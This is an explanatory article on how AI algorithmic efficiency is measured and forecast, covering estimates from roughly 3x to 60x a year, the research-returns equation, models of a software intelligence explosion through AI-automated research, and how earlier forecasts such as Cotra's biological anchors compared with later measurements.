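# Forecasts of future rates of algorithmic progress in AI

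## What algorithmic progress is and how its speed is measured

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence, also called software progress, is the fall over time in the computing power that developers need to reach a given level of performance, due to better methods rather than better chips. An AI model begins as a large set of random numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them step by step on example data, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Better methods, from new architectures (the layout of a model's calculations) to better training procedures, reduce that arithmetic, and most measurements also include the effect of better data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running collection of measurements by a research institute that tracks trends in AI, groups all of these under one name.

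By most recent estimates, better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance several-fold each year. Some forecasters expect this pace to hold, some expect it to slow as the easy ideas run out, and others expect it to speed up as AI systems take over part of the research. All of these forecasts start from an estimate of the current rate, which has proved hard to measure precisely.

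### A worked case

A simple way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a score and count the arithmetic needed to train successive models to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) uses the score of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a test in which programs label photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks, mostly from public code, until each matched that score, and counted the floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) the training took.

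GoogLeNet reached AlexNet's accuracy with 4.3 times less computing, MobileNet with 11 times less, two versions of ShuffleNet with 21 and 25 times less, and EfficientNet, in 2019, with 44 times less. The total computing is the number of passes through the photographs multiplied by the operations in each pass. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per pass. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes, but each pass took more than twice as many operations as AlexNet's. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the long-run trend of improvement in chips, gave about an 11-fold improvement.

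Even in this clean case, the measured saving depends on choices such as when to stop training. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the remaining passes added a few tenths of a point. If training had stopped after 62 passes, the saving would be 30x instead of 44x. Raising the target to the score of a later network, ResNet-50, gave nearly the same rate of progress on the same test. Progress was much faster in machine translation, with a 61x saving in three years.

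The method also misses any progress made before somebody first reaches the score. AlexNet was a large advance over earlier methods, and nobody knows how much computing those methods would have needed to match it. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up an early game-playing system to the strength of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, could have taken 1,000 times the computing or more. They therefore think 44x may greatly understate progress in image recognition over the period.

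### Halving times, yearly factors and effective compute

Researchers express the speed as a halving time or a yearly efficiency factor. The halving time is the number of months in which the required computing power falls by half, and the yearly factor is how many times less computing power developers need after a year. A halving time of *h* months gives a yearly factor of 2^(12/*h*). A halving time of 8 months therefore gives 2^1.5, or about 2.8x a year, and the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured give about 1.7x. A factor of 10x a year corresponds to a halving time of 3.6 months. Differences in the yearly factor compound, so three years of progress reduce the required computing power 27-fold at 3x a year and 1,000-fold at 10x.

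Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. A company that trains with 5 times the computing power it used two years earlier, using methods that have become 9 times as efficient, has 45 times the effective compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gave a stylised illustration for language models from 2014 to 2023, in which physical computing power grew about a million-fold and efficiency about 22,000-fold, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. They warned against taking the efficiency figure literally, since they found no direct saving of even 10,000-fold in their data.

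The multiplication also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every size of training run. Some methods, called scale-dependent innovations, save more in larger runs, so their efficiency factor depends on the size of the run.

### Training and running, frontier and catch-up

Training efficiency concerns the compute needed to train a model, and inference efficiency the compute needed to run it. Hernandez and Brown found that the two improved at similar speeds in image recognition, though they had few data points. Both matter to forecasts, because training efficiency determines how capable a model a given budget can produce, and inference efficiency determines how many copies of a model a given stock of chips can run. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) treats inference efficiency as the relevant kind for any scenario in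 which AI systems do AI research, because it determines the size of the automated workforce.

Frontier progress is improvement in what the most advanced models can do. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that others have already reached. The gap between them comes partly from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities with 3% of the parent's training compute. Distillation does save compute for developers who are catching up, but the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the parent. It also does little for the leading developer. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter, Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that a developer cannot use distillation to go beyond the capabilities of the largest model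 it has trained.

### Current estimates

The older benchmark figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who fitted a formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The formula relates a model's error in predicting text to its number of parameters and the amount of text it was trained on, and it lets each parameter and each word count for more each year. Since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times text, the two yearly gains multiply. The study found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7x a year, which most writers round to 3x. This figure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, and leaves out post-training, the later stages that shape a model's skills.

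Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a broader yardstick. They merged the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number *C*, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and related it to training compute *F*:

$$C = k \log F + b$$

Here *k* measures how much capability rises with a proportional increase in training compute, and *b* captures everything else, meaning the quality of the methods and data. To find *k*, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within families that share a training recipe. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and with an average *k* of 0.168 the yearly saving in compute is exp(0.297/0.168), about 6x. This estimate depends heavily on *k*, which came from only three families, all Meta's LLaMA models. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives 4x and the LLaMA 3.1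 family 20x, a difference they could not explain. Their central figures also imply that better methods at constant training compute would raise capability by 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the frontier's actual gain of 0.55 units.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, measured catch-up directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. At each level of a composite benchmark score, MIRI picked out the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them and fitted a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year, while an average that weights the levels by subjective judgement gives about 60-fold. Lines fitted to so few points can be very inaccurate. GPT-5 appeared about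 a month after Grok 4, with similar scores and around a fifth of the training compute, and Anson Ho points out that this pair alone would imply a 5^12-fold saving a year, more than 200 million-fold. MIRI made a more cautious forecast of 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates progress in inference from the price of running a benchmark at a given score between April 2024 and November 2025. It uses models with freely downloadable weights, since any provider can host these and competition keeps the mark-up low. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price fell 4.6-fold a year, or 3.2-fold after removing the contribution of cheaper hardware. A mathematics benchmark gave nearly the same hardware-adjusted rate. These figures cover only models that offered the best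 score for their price when they appeared. Across all the open models in the sample, the GPQA price fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would explain. The hardware-adjusted figure is therefore 0.85x, so the computing needed for a given score rose slightly even as the price fell.

| Estimate | What it measures | Models covered | Efficiency factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
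| Ho and colleagues, 2024 (historical) | Pretraining compute for a fixed error in predicting text | 2012–2023 | About 3x (95% interval 1.8x to 6.3x) |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | Training compute for a fixed combined benchmark score, at the frontier | Frontier models up to 2025 | About 6x (1x to 50x across model families) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Computing needed to run a model at a fixed benchmark score | April 2024 to November 2025 | About 3x (90% interval 1.5x to 6.8x on GPQA Diamond) |
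| MIRI | Training compute to catch up with a score already reached | 2023–2025 | 16x (median) to 60x (weighted average) |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training compute for a fixed capability, post-training included; one researcher's best guess | Recent language models | About 10x (80% interval 2x to 50x) |

The figures differ largely because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate stops before reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and it excludes the post-training that produces them. MIRI tracks the cheapest model at each level, and later developers can learn from the first to reach that level, whereas the frontier estimate of 6x deliberately excludes distilled models. Gundlach and colleagues measure running costs, so the match between their 3x and the older 3x for training is a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic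 progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay by a self-declared non-expert, attributes the inference figure mainly to distillation. Scarce data widens every range, because companies seldom publish their training compute and benchmarks stop being useful within a year or two. The statistical models also add error. The 2024 model assumes that all developers are equally good at any given date, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption alone could make the growth rate wrong by up to a factor of nine.

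Direct comparisons of individual models support the smaller figures in the table. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge, an improvement that Anson Ho converts to algorithmic progress of 2x to 5x a year. The February 2026 essay examines nanochat, a small public training program that matches GPT-2, a 2019 model, for $73, where OpenAI spent roughly $43,000. Cheaper hardware accounts for perhaps a factor of 6, and the remaining factor of 100 over seven years is a little under 2x a year. Ho observes that progress of 10x a year would imply a million-fold efficiency gap between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have fairly similar designs and were released less than six years apart. He suggests that better data and scale-dependent gains could explain the difference. A rate of 10x is therefore easier to believe for the last few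 years, with post-training counted, than for the whole period since 2019.

### The equation behind most forecasts

To project a rate forward, forecasters need a rule that connects progress to the effort behind it. Most of them use a version of one equation, which Tadepalli traces to the economist Charles Jones's work on growth in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, R^{\lambda}\, A^{1-\beta}$$

*A* is the level of efficiency that researchers have reached so far, and *dA/dt* is the speed at which it rises. *R* is research input, the effort that goes into finding better methods. In some models it includes only researchers, human or artificial, while in others it also includes experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas. The constant δ (delta) sets the units.

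The exponent λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and accounts for duplicated work. When more people search at once, some of them find the same things, so with λ at 0.5, doubling research input makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find. For example, developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and amount of text, so they can't make those gains again. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, δ*R*^λ*A*^(−β). With β at 1 and research input constant, that growth rate halves every time efficiency doubles. Steady exponential progress therefore requires growing research input. The leading laboratories have supplied this growth, and Tadepalli estimates that their staff has grown about 2.4x a year since late 2022.

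Returns to research, written *r*, fold λ and β into one number. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input, all the effort spent to date, doubles once. When input grows at a steady rate, *r* equals λ/β. For example:

- With *r* = 2, doubling cumulative research input multiplies efficiency by 2², which is 4.
- With *r* = 0.5, the same doubling multiplies efficiency by 2^0.5, which is about 1.4.

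When AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency doubles the research they can do. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, so progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, each doubling of effort less than doubles efficiency, so progress slows. Published estimates of *r* include values both above and below 1.

Over a period of steady growth, *r* is the logarithm of the yearly efficiency factor divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor of research input, so replacing a measured efficiency factor of 3x with 10x roughly doubles *r*. In simulations, Tadepalli found that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a self-sustaining acceleration occurs in his model, more than knowing all his other inputs combined would.

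## The cases for steady, slower and faster progress

Forecasters who accept the same research equation can still expect very different rates of progress because they disagree about future research input. If research input keeps growing as it has, efficiency will keep growing at a steady pace. If laboratories can no longer multiply their staff and spending, progress will slow within a year or two. If AI systems do the research themselves, each gain in efficiency will add research effort, and progress could keep accelerating.

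### Steady progress

The proportional growth rate of efficiency is δ*R*^λ*A*^(−β), so growing research input pushes it up and growing efficiency pushes it down. Suppose input grows at a constant rate *n*, and call the growth rate of efficiency *g*. Then *R*^λ grows at the rate λ*n*, while *A*^(−β) shrinks at the rate β*g*. The two effects cancel when β*g* equals λ*n*, which gives

$$g = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, n = r\,n$$

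Efficiency therefore grows *r* times as fast as research input, with both rates measured in log points (the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor). If research input grows by 0.86 log points a year, it multiplies by e^0.86, or about 2.4, each year, which is close to the growth in laboratory staff that Tadepalli estimates. With *r* at 1.07, efficiency grows by 1.07 × 0.86 = 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5x (e^0.92).

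Progress also returns to this rate after a disturbance. A year with a large discovery leaves researchers with harder problems, so later gains are smaller until growth returns to *rn*. With λ at 1 and the numbers above, a small departure from the steady rate shrinks by more than half within a year. This is one way uneven discoveries can produce a smooth trend. Steady growth also doesn't require high returns. With *r* at 0.5, efficiency would still grow about 1.5x a year as long as input grew 2.4x a year.

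Forecasters usually estimate *r* by dividing past growth in efficiency by past growth in input, so multiplying *r* by the same input growth gives back the past rate. This calculation is therefore not independent evidence that the trend will last.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI progress beyond human level, extrapolate the trend by multiplying three yearly factors: 1.5x from cheaper chips, 2.5x from growing investment and 3x from better algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to 10x a year in effective compute, or 10 billion-fold over a decade. Their 3x is cautious, since they also cite the more recent estimate of 6x. They point out that algorithmic efficiency has improved steadily for about a decade, first in image recognition and then in language, and that the gains came largely from many small changes that add up. A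 trend with many small sources is less likely to break when one of them runs out. They think the pace might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but consider it equally possible that current methods reach their limits by then.

They also work out a scenario in which investment stops growing. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would still cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This scenario is less cautious than it looks because, under the research equation, the algorithmic part of the saving continues only if research input keeps growing, and some of that input is computing power for experiments. A long freeze in investment would probably slow the algorithmic gains, unless AI systems took over enough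 of the research to make up for it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) extrapolates more aggressively. It assumes that training efficiency improves 3x a year and that post-training improvements add a further 3x, based on an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic. Combined with 4.5x annual growth in physical computing power, this makes effective training compute grow more than 30x a year. The forecast assumes that past rates will continue, but MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the source of their first 3x, a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, measures past improvements and doesn't argue at length about how to extend them.

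In a 2025 passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that companies regularly find "compute multipliers", many of about 1.2x, some of about 2x and occasionally one of about 10x. His team had put the yearly gain at 1.68x in 2020, and he guessed that it had risen to about 4x. If he is right, ideas had not begun to run out by 2025, though research input had also grown a great deal since 2020.

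### Slower progress

Research input cannot multiply at its recent rate for long. At 2.4x a year, it would grow more than 5,000-fold in a decade, turning a laboratory of 1,000 researchers into one of over 5 million. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), which makes a case for faster progress, puts the number of people worldwide who do any kind of AI software research at perhaps hundreds of thousands. Investment growth of 2.5x a year would be similarly hard to sustain, since it amounts to nearly 10,000-fold in a decade.

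The equation shows how quickly progress would slow if input stopped growing. The calculation is simplest when λ is 1, meaning that researchers never duplicate each other's work. Multiplying both sides by *A*^(β−1) and integrating over time shows that *A*^β is proportional to cumulative research input, so efficiency is proportional to cumulative input raised to the power 1/β, which equals *r* in this case.

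If input has long grown by 0.86 log points a year, all past research adds up to 1/0.86, or about 1.16 years of research at the current level. The first year of flat input therefore nearly doubles the total, while the fifth adds only about 19% to it. After *t* years the total has grown by a factor of 1 + 0.86*t*, so efficiency has grown by (1 + 0.86*t*)^*r*. Its growth rate *G*, which starts at *G*₀, is then

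$$G(t) = \frac{G_0}{1 + 0.86\,t}$$

The rate starts at 0.92 log points a year (2.5x) and falls to 0.49 (about 1.6x) after one year and 0.17 (about 1.2x) after five. Efficiency grows about 6-fold over the five years, compared with 100-fold on the steady path.

High returns to research don't prevent this slowdown, because *r* affects only the starting rate. The speed of the slowdown depends on λ and on how fast input grew beforehand. After faster growth, the stock of past research is smaller relative to one current year of research, so further years at the same level sooner stop adding much to it. Duplicated work makes the slowdown gentler, because holding staffing flat loses less when extra researchers were adding little. With λ at 0.5, the denominator becomes 1 + 0.43*t*, and the rate is about 1.9x a year after one year and 1.3x after five. If the growth of input halved instead of stopping,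 efficiency growth would settle at about 1.6x a year.

Other fields have sustained exponential progress only by adding people. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein's group expects AI research to become harder in the same way, but thinks automation could more than make up for it.

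*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Steven Byrnes, sorts past improvements into five groups. Several of these look hard to repeat, which is another argument for a slowdown.

The core learning algorithm had one very large improvement, in 2017 and 2018, when developers replaced recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, with the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Byrnes thinks that all changes to the core algorithm since then add up to less than 10x, or about 30% a year. He credits 2x or 3x to mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each word, and less than 1.5x to five other well-known changes combined. He allows another 2x for tricks he hasn't counted. The 2022 correction to the balance between model size and amount of training text also helped, but he regards it as fixing a single mistake.

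Engineering optimisations fit the training process to particular chips. Byrnes guesses that they can make a careless first version 20 times as efficient, and that a further 3x improvement may still be possible many months later. The gains on each setup are limited, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a number can't take up less than one bit. New chips allow new optimisations, but many of these only restore the efficiency that the old setup had reached.

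In Byrnes's account, better data is the group of changes most likely to keep producing gains. Companies pay experts to write training examples and use their largest models to generate more. As those models improve, so do the small models distilled from them, though this mostly speeds up catch-up progress. Byrnes puts changes that let models handle longer texts in a separate group, which he considers very important but can't quantify. The remaining group, which he doesn't treat as efficiency, includes training on human feedback, long reasoning before answering, image handling and tool use.

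His rough accounting for nanochat, the small public program that matches GPT-2, follows the same division. He attributes the 100-fold saving that remains after cheaper hardware to better data (8x), learning algorithms (5x) and engineering (2.5x).

Byrnes also disputes the higher estimates of the current rate. In his example, a Transformer beats a recurrent network by some factor at the scale of 2018 and by ten times that factor at the scale of 2025. Even if nobody improved the Transformer in between, the method behind the older 3x estimate would record a further 10x of algorithmic progress, only because training runs grew. If much of the measured trend arises this way, it will weaken when training runs stop growing, regardless of the number of researchers. Byrnes also finds Amodei's figure of 4x a year implausible, since it would compound to 16,000-fold over seven years. He suspects double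 counting. When a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity that it can use might drop from 60% to 40%. If its engineers bring the share back to 60%, the company may count a 1.5x algorithmic gain, though an outsider would see only that it now has more computing power.

Byrnes doesn't forecast the future of language models, and he admits that he has no experience training them. He raised his estimate for the core algorithm from 3–5x to 10x after readers objected. His classification of improvements supports a forecast of slower progress only if no new kinds of improvement replace the old ones. The category he leaves out of his efficiency count includes reasoning models, which are among the most important recent advances. Forecasters can accept that each idea yields only limited gains and still predict steady progress because they expect new ideas to keep arriving.

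### Faster progress

The case for acceleration changes who does the research. Suppose that AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips. The argument then has three steps:

1. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research input *R* is proportional to efficiency *A*.
2. Putting *A* in place of *R* in the equation makes the growth rate of efficiency proportional to *A*^λ × *A*^(−β), which is *A*^(λ−β).
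3. If λ is larger than β, this growth rate rises as *A* rises, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, it stays constant.

Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if *r*, which is λ/β, is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If λ is 1, each doubling makes progress 1.4 times as fast when *r* is 2 and half as fast when *r* is 0.5. The change is much more gradual when *r* is close to 1. At an *r* of 1.07, the pace would double only after about 15 doublings of efficiency, a gain of more than 30,000-fold.

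Eth and Davidson explain the same threshold with an imaginary laboratory where each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The laboratory starts with one AI researcher and needs two papers to double efficiency, which takes two months. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, they need 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AI researchers finish it in 1.5 months. If each later doubling also needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, it takes three quarters as long, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. The threshold between slowing and accelerating progress is a twofold rise in papers from one doubling to the next. Eth and Davidson assume that physical limits would eventually slow progress.

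Eth and Davidson first consider how much research AI could do before this feedback loop begins. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that could train a leading model in early 2025 could afterwards use the same chips to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expect the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years, which would soon give automated research far more labour than human research. The first such systems may need a lot of computing power to run, however. If they took thousands of seconds to match one second of expert thought, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect the AI thinking time required to fall quickly. Their rough guess is that the extra labour could shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from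 about six months to one or two months.

Part of the acceleration could come before full automation. Once AI systems can do 95% of research tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the remaining 5%, which would get 20 times as much human effort as before.

The new pace then rises if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Eth and Davidson start from measured values in image recognition and related fields, most of them above 1, then lower their best guess to between 0.5 and 2 because a fixed stock of chips limits experiments. In their illustration, the first doubling of efficiency takes one month. If *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency still grows about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress slows sharply. That gain would match their rough estimate of a year's total progress in leading AI systems in early 2025, including gains from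 chips and spending. If *r* is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Eth and Davidson reluctantly put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming fixed hardware and no deliberate human intervention. Davidson and Houlden later simulated the process in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

Steady progress after full automation would require *r* to be almost exactly 1, which looks like an unlikely coincidence. Eth and Davidson suggest that governments and companies might keep it there by putting up barriers when progress seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow, much as lockdowns kept the spread of COVID roughly constant for long periods.

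In practice the stock of chips would probably keep growing, and progress could then speed up even with *r* below 1. If computing power grows at a rate *h*, the AI research workforce grows at *h* + *g*, because both more chips and better algorithms add AI researchers. The steady-state rule becomes *g* = *r*(*h* + *g*), which gives

$$g = \frac{r\,h}{1 - r}$$

With *r* at 0.5 and AI doing the research, efficiency grows as fast as computing power. The chip and investment trends that Genewein and colleagues cite imply that both would grow 3.75x a year, whereas a human workforce growing 2.4x a year would improve efficiency 1.5x a year. This assumes that the larger AI workforce has enough computing power for experiments. Genewein and colleagues note that the number of human researchers behind Moore's law took decades to grow 18-fold, while an AI workforce could grow that much in a little over a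 year at the same cost if effective compute grew 10x a year. They add that AI researchers would still have to wait for the results of experiments.

### The time needed to retrain

One objection to very fast progress is that training each new leading model takes months. Eth and Davidson answer that some improvements need little or no retraining, such as better prompts, better software around the model and short rounds of further training. Developers could also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company can make its next run three times shorter and still train with 10 times as much effective compute. If each run is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, the total training time stays below a limit, however many runs there are. When the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, that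 limit is 20 months. At 75%, it is eight months. Efficiency used to shorten runs can't also be used to train smarter models, so the explosion would be slower. Eth and Davidson accept that shortening the runs might use up so much of the gain that progress no longer accelerates.

Davidson estimated the delay from retraining in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, which also published his report with Eth. His central guess is that software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the training time, which uses one more doubling. The pace therefore doubles every six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The delay matters more in extreme scenarios, such as one where a single doubling would be enough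 to double the pace and retraining would raise the requirement to two.

His spreadsheet model gave much longer delays. In it, AI has just automated all AI research, and the company splits its training compute evenly between research and continuous retraining. The table gives the months until the modelled software level becomes infinite, a stand-in for the point where some real limit would take over.

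| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First training run of 100 days | First training run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The spreadsheet assumes that full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. The 20% estimate assumes that automation arrives gradually and that companies shorten their runs along the way. Davidson concludes that retraining wouldn't stop the acceleration but would make an explosion in under 10 months unlikely, unless training runs have already shrunk to about a month or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large. The 20% estimate also depends on developers being able to spread a training run over more chips freely. If they can't, the delay could be much longer.

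Training data could also slow progress. Much of today's improvement in data comes from human experts, who can't supply examples of better-than-human work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that this would slow the feedback loop but argues that the loop would continue, because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, can already produce data of superhuman quality.

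### Where the forecasts part

Most of the disagreement comes down to a few questions:

- How long can companies keep multiplying their researchers and computing power? With human researchers, even a high *r* can't sustain the pace once this growth stops.
- Is *r* above or below 1 for the kind of efficiency that lets more AI researchers run on the same chips?
- Can more research labour make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments?
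- How much do AI systems already add to research, and how much of the work must they take over before the feedback loop matters?
- Do new kinds of improvement, such as those in post-training, appear as fast as the old ones run out?
- Can developers keep improving training data once models are better than the people who supply it?
- How far are current methods from the limits of what a fixed amount of computing power can do?
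- Does progress depend on many small improvements, which make a trend easier to extend, or on a few large ones that nobody can schedule?

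## Past forecasts of algorithmic progress and how they fared

Enough time has passed since 2020 to compare several published forecasts with later measurements. The earliest extrapolated the efficiency trend in image recognition, but language models improved faster. More recent forecasts mostly concern how much AI systems will speed up AI research, and some have overestimated the speedup while others have underestimated it.

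### Image recognition as the starting point

Hernandez and Brown mainly measured past progress, but other people based forecasts on their 16-month halving time (1.7x a year) because hardly anyone else had measured the trend. They also pointed to a similar pace in an older field, mixed integer programming, which is used in planning and scheduling. On fixed hardware, the time commercial software took to solve these problems halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. In 2024, Ho and colleagues published a faster rate than either for language models, a halving time of 8.4 months (2.7x a year).

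Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the image-recognition trend in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". The report forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated the compute needed to train such a model with 2020 methods, reduced it each year for algorithmic progress, and estimated when somebody could afford it. Her starting estimates came from six comparisons, or anchors. For each one, she set a halving time for the compute requirement and a limit on the total reduction.

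| Anchor | Compute needed with 2020 methods (median, FLOP) | Halving time | Maximum reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: what a human brain computes while growing up | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10^31 | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome: a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-sized network, medium-length tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
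| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution: what all animal brains have computed since the first ones | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

These halving times amount to 1.2x to 1.4x a year, so Cotra deliberately assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test such as labelling photographs, but could not do so for a transformative model, since none existed. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her other source was a second-hand summary of a 2013 survey, which reported halving times of 13 to 36 months across six domains. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model, and she expected many readers to change the numbers.

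### Six years of compounding

With a 2-year halving time, the compute needed would fall 8-fold (three halvings) over the six years from 2020 to 2026. With an 8.4-month halving time, it would fall about 380-fold (about 8.6 halvings).

| Rate | Halvings in six years | Total saving |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, slowest (3.5 years) | 1.7 | 3.3x |
| Cotra, fastest (2 years) | 3 | 8x |
| Hernandez and Brown (16 months) | 4.5 | 23x |
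| Ho and colleagues, 2024 (8.4 months) | 8.6 | 380x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, frontier models (6x a year) | 15.5 | 47,000x |

Cotra's fastest rate falls short of the 2024 language-model trend by a factor of almost 50. That trend comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, so much of the faster progress had already happened when Cotra wrote, but nobody had measured it yet. The 380x figure assumes that the trend continued after 2023.

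Her limits also look too low. At 2.7x a year, a 100-fold reduction takes less than five years, so two of the six anchors would have reached their limits by 2025. This test is looser than the one on rates, because her limits apply to the compute needed for a transformative model, while the measured trend is for predicting text.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, draws on John Crox's comparison of forecast and measured growth in effective compute. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, as did Tom Davidson in his 2023 update of her model, but it grew 10.7x a year. They expected algorithmic progress of 1.3x a year, and the measured rate was 3.0x. That difference explains about three quarters of the gap in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Much of the rest probably comes from longer training runs, which both models left out. When Crox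 put the measured figures into Davidson's model, its median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work) moved from 2043 to 2030.

Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the choice of benchmark. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2020, and efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where researchers have found fewer of the possible improvements. This explains only part of the error. Cotra also lowered the Hernandez and Brown rate of 1.7x a year, and that adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 1.3x and 3x.

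### Cotra's revision in 2022

Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). Most of the change had little to do with the measured rate of algorithmic progress. She had lowered her threshold for transformative AI because a system that automates most machine-learning research might be enough. If building an AI scientist would otherwise take ten more years, AI systems that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year.

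Cotra conceded that her original forecast of algorithmic progress was a simple trend line she hadn't thought much about. She wanted to replace it with a model in which progress depends on research effort, including effort by AI systems that are not yet transformative. She raised her estimate of the computing power a dollar could buy in 2020 almost tenfold, but gave no new halving time for algorithms. A commenter asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, when newer data reportedly suggested it doubled every year. The one-year estimate was closer to the later measurement than Cotra's or Hernandez and Brown's.

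### The Direct Approach, 2023

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model of 2023 also asked when effective compute would reach the level needed for transformative AI, but it derived that level from the scaling behaviour of language models. It used probability distributions where Cotra had used single halving times, and ran the calculation many times with different draws. For algorithmic progress it needed three numbers:

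- The baseline was again computer vision, though from a newer estimate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (2.5x), with an 80% interval from 1.8x to 6x.
- A multiplier adjusted this rate for the move from vision to potentially transformative models. Its values came from a poll of Epoch's own researchers.
- A limit capped the total gain in efficiency after 2023. The median in the published specification is about 160,000-fold, and the 80% interval runs from under 200-fold to about a trillion-fold.

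The limit slows progress gradually. If *v* is the efficiency that the trend alone would give and *l* is the limit, the model sets efficiency to

$$A = l\left(1 - e^{-v/l}\right)$$

Efficiency is only 5% below trend when the trend has reached a tenth of the limit, and 37% below when the trend equals the limit.

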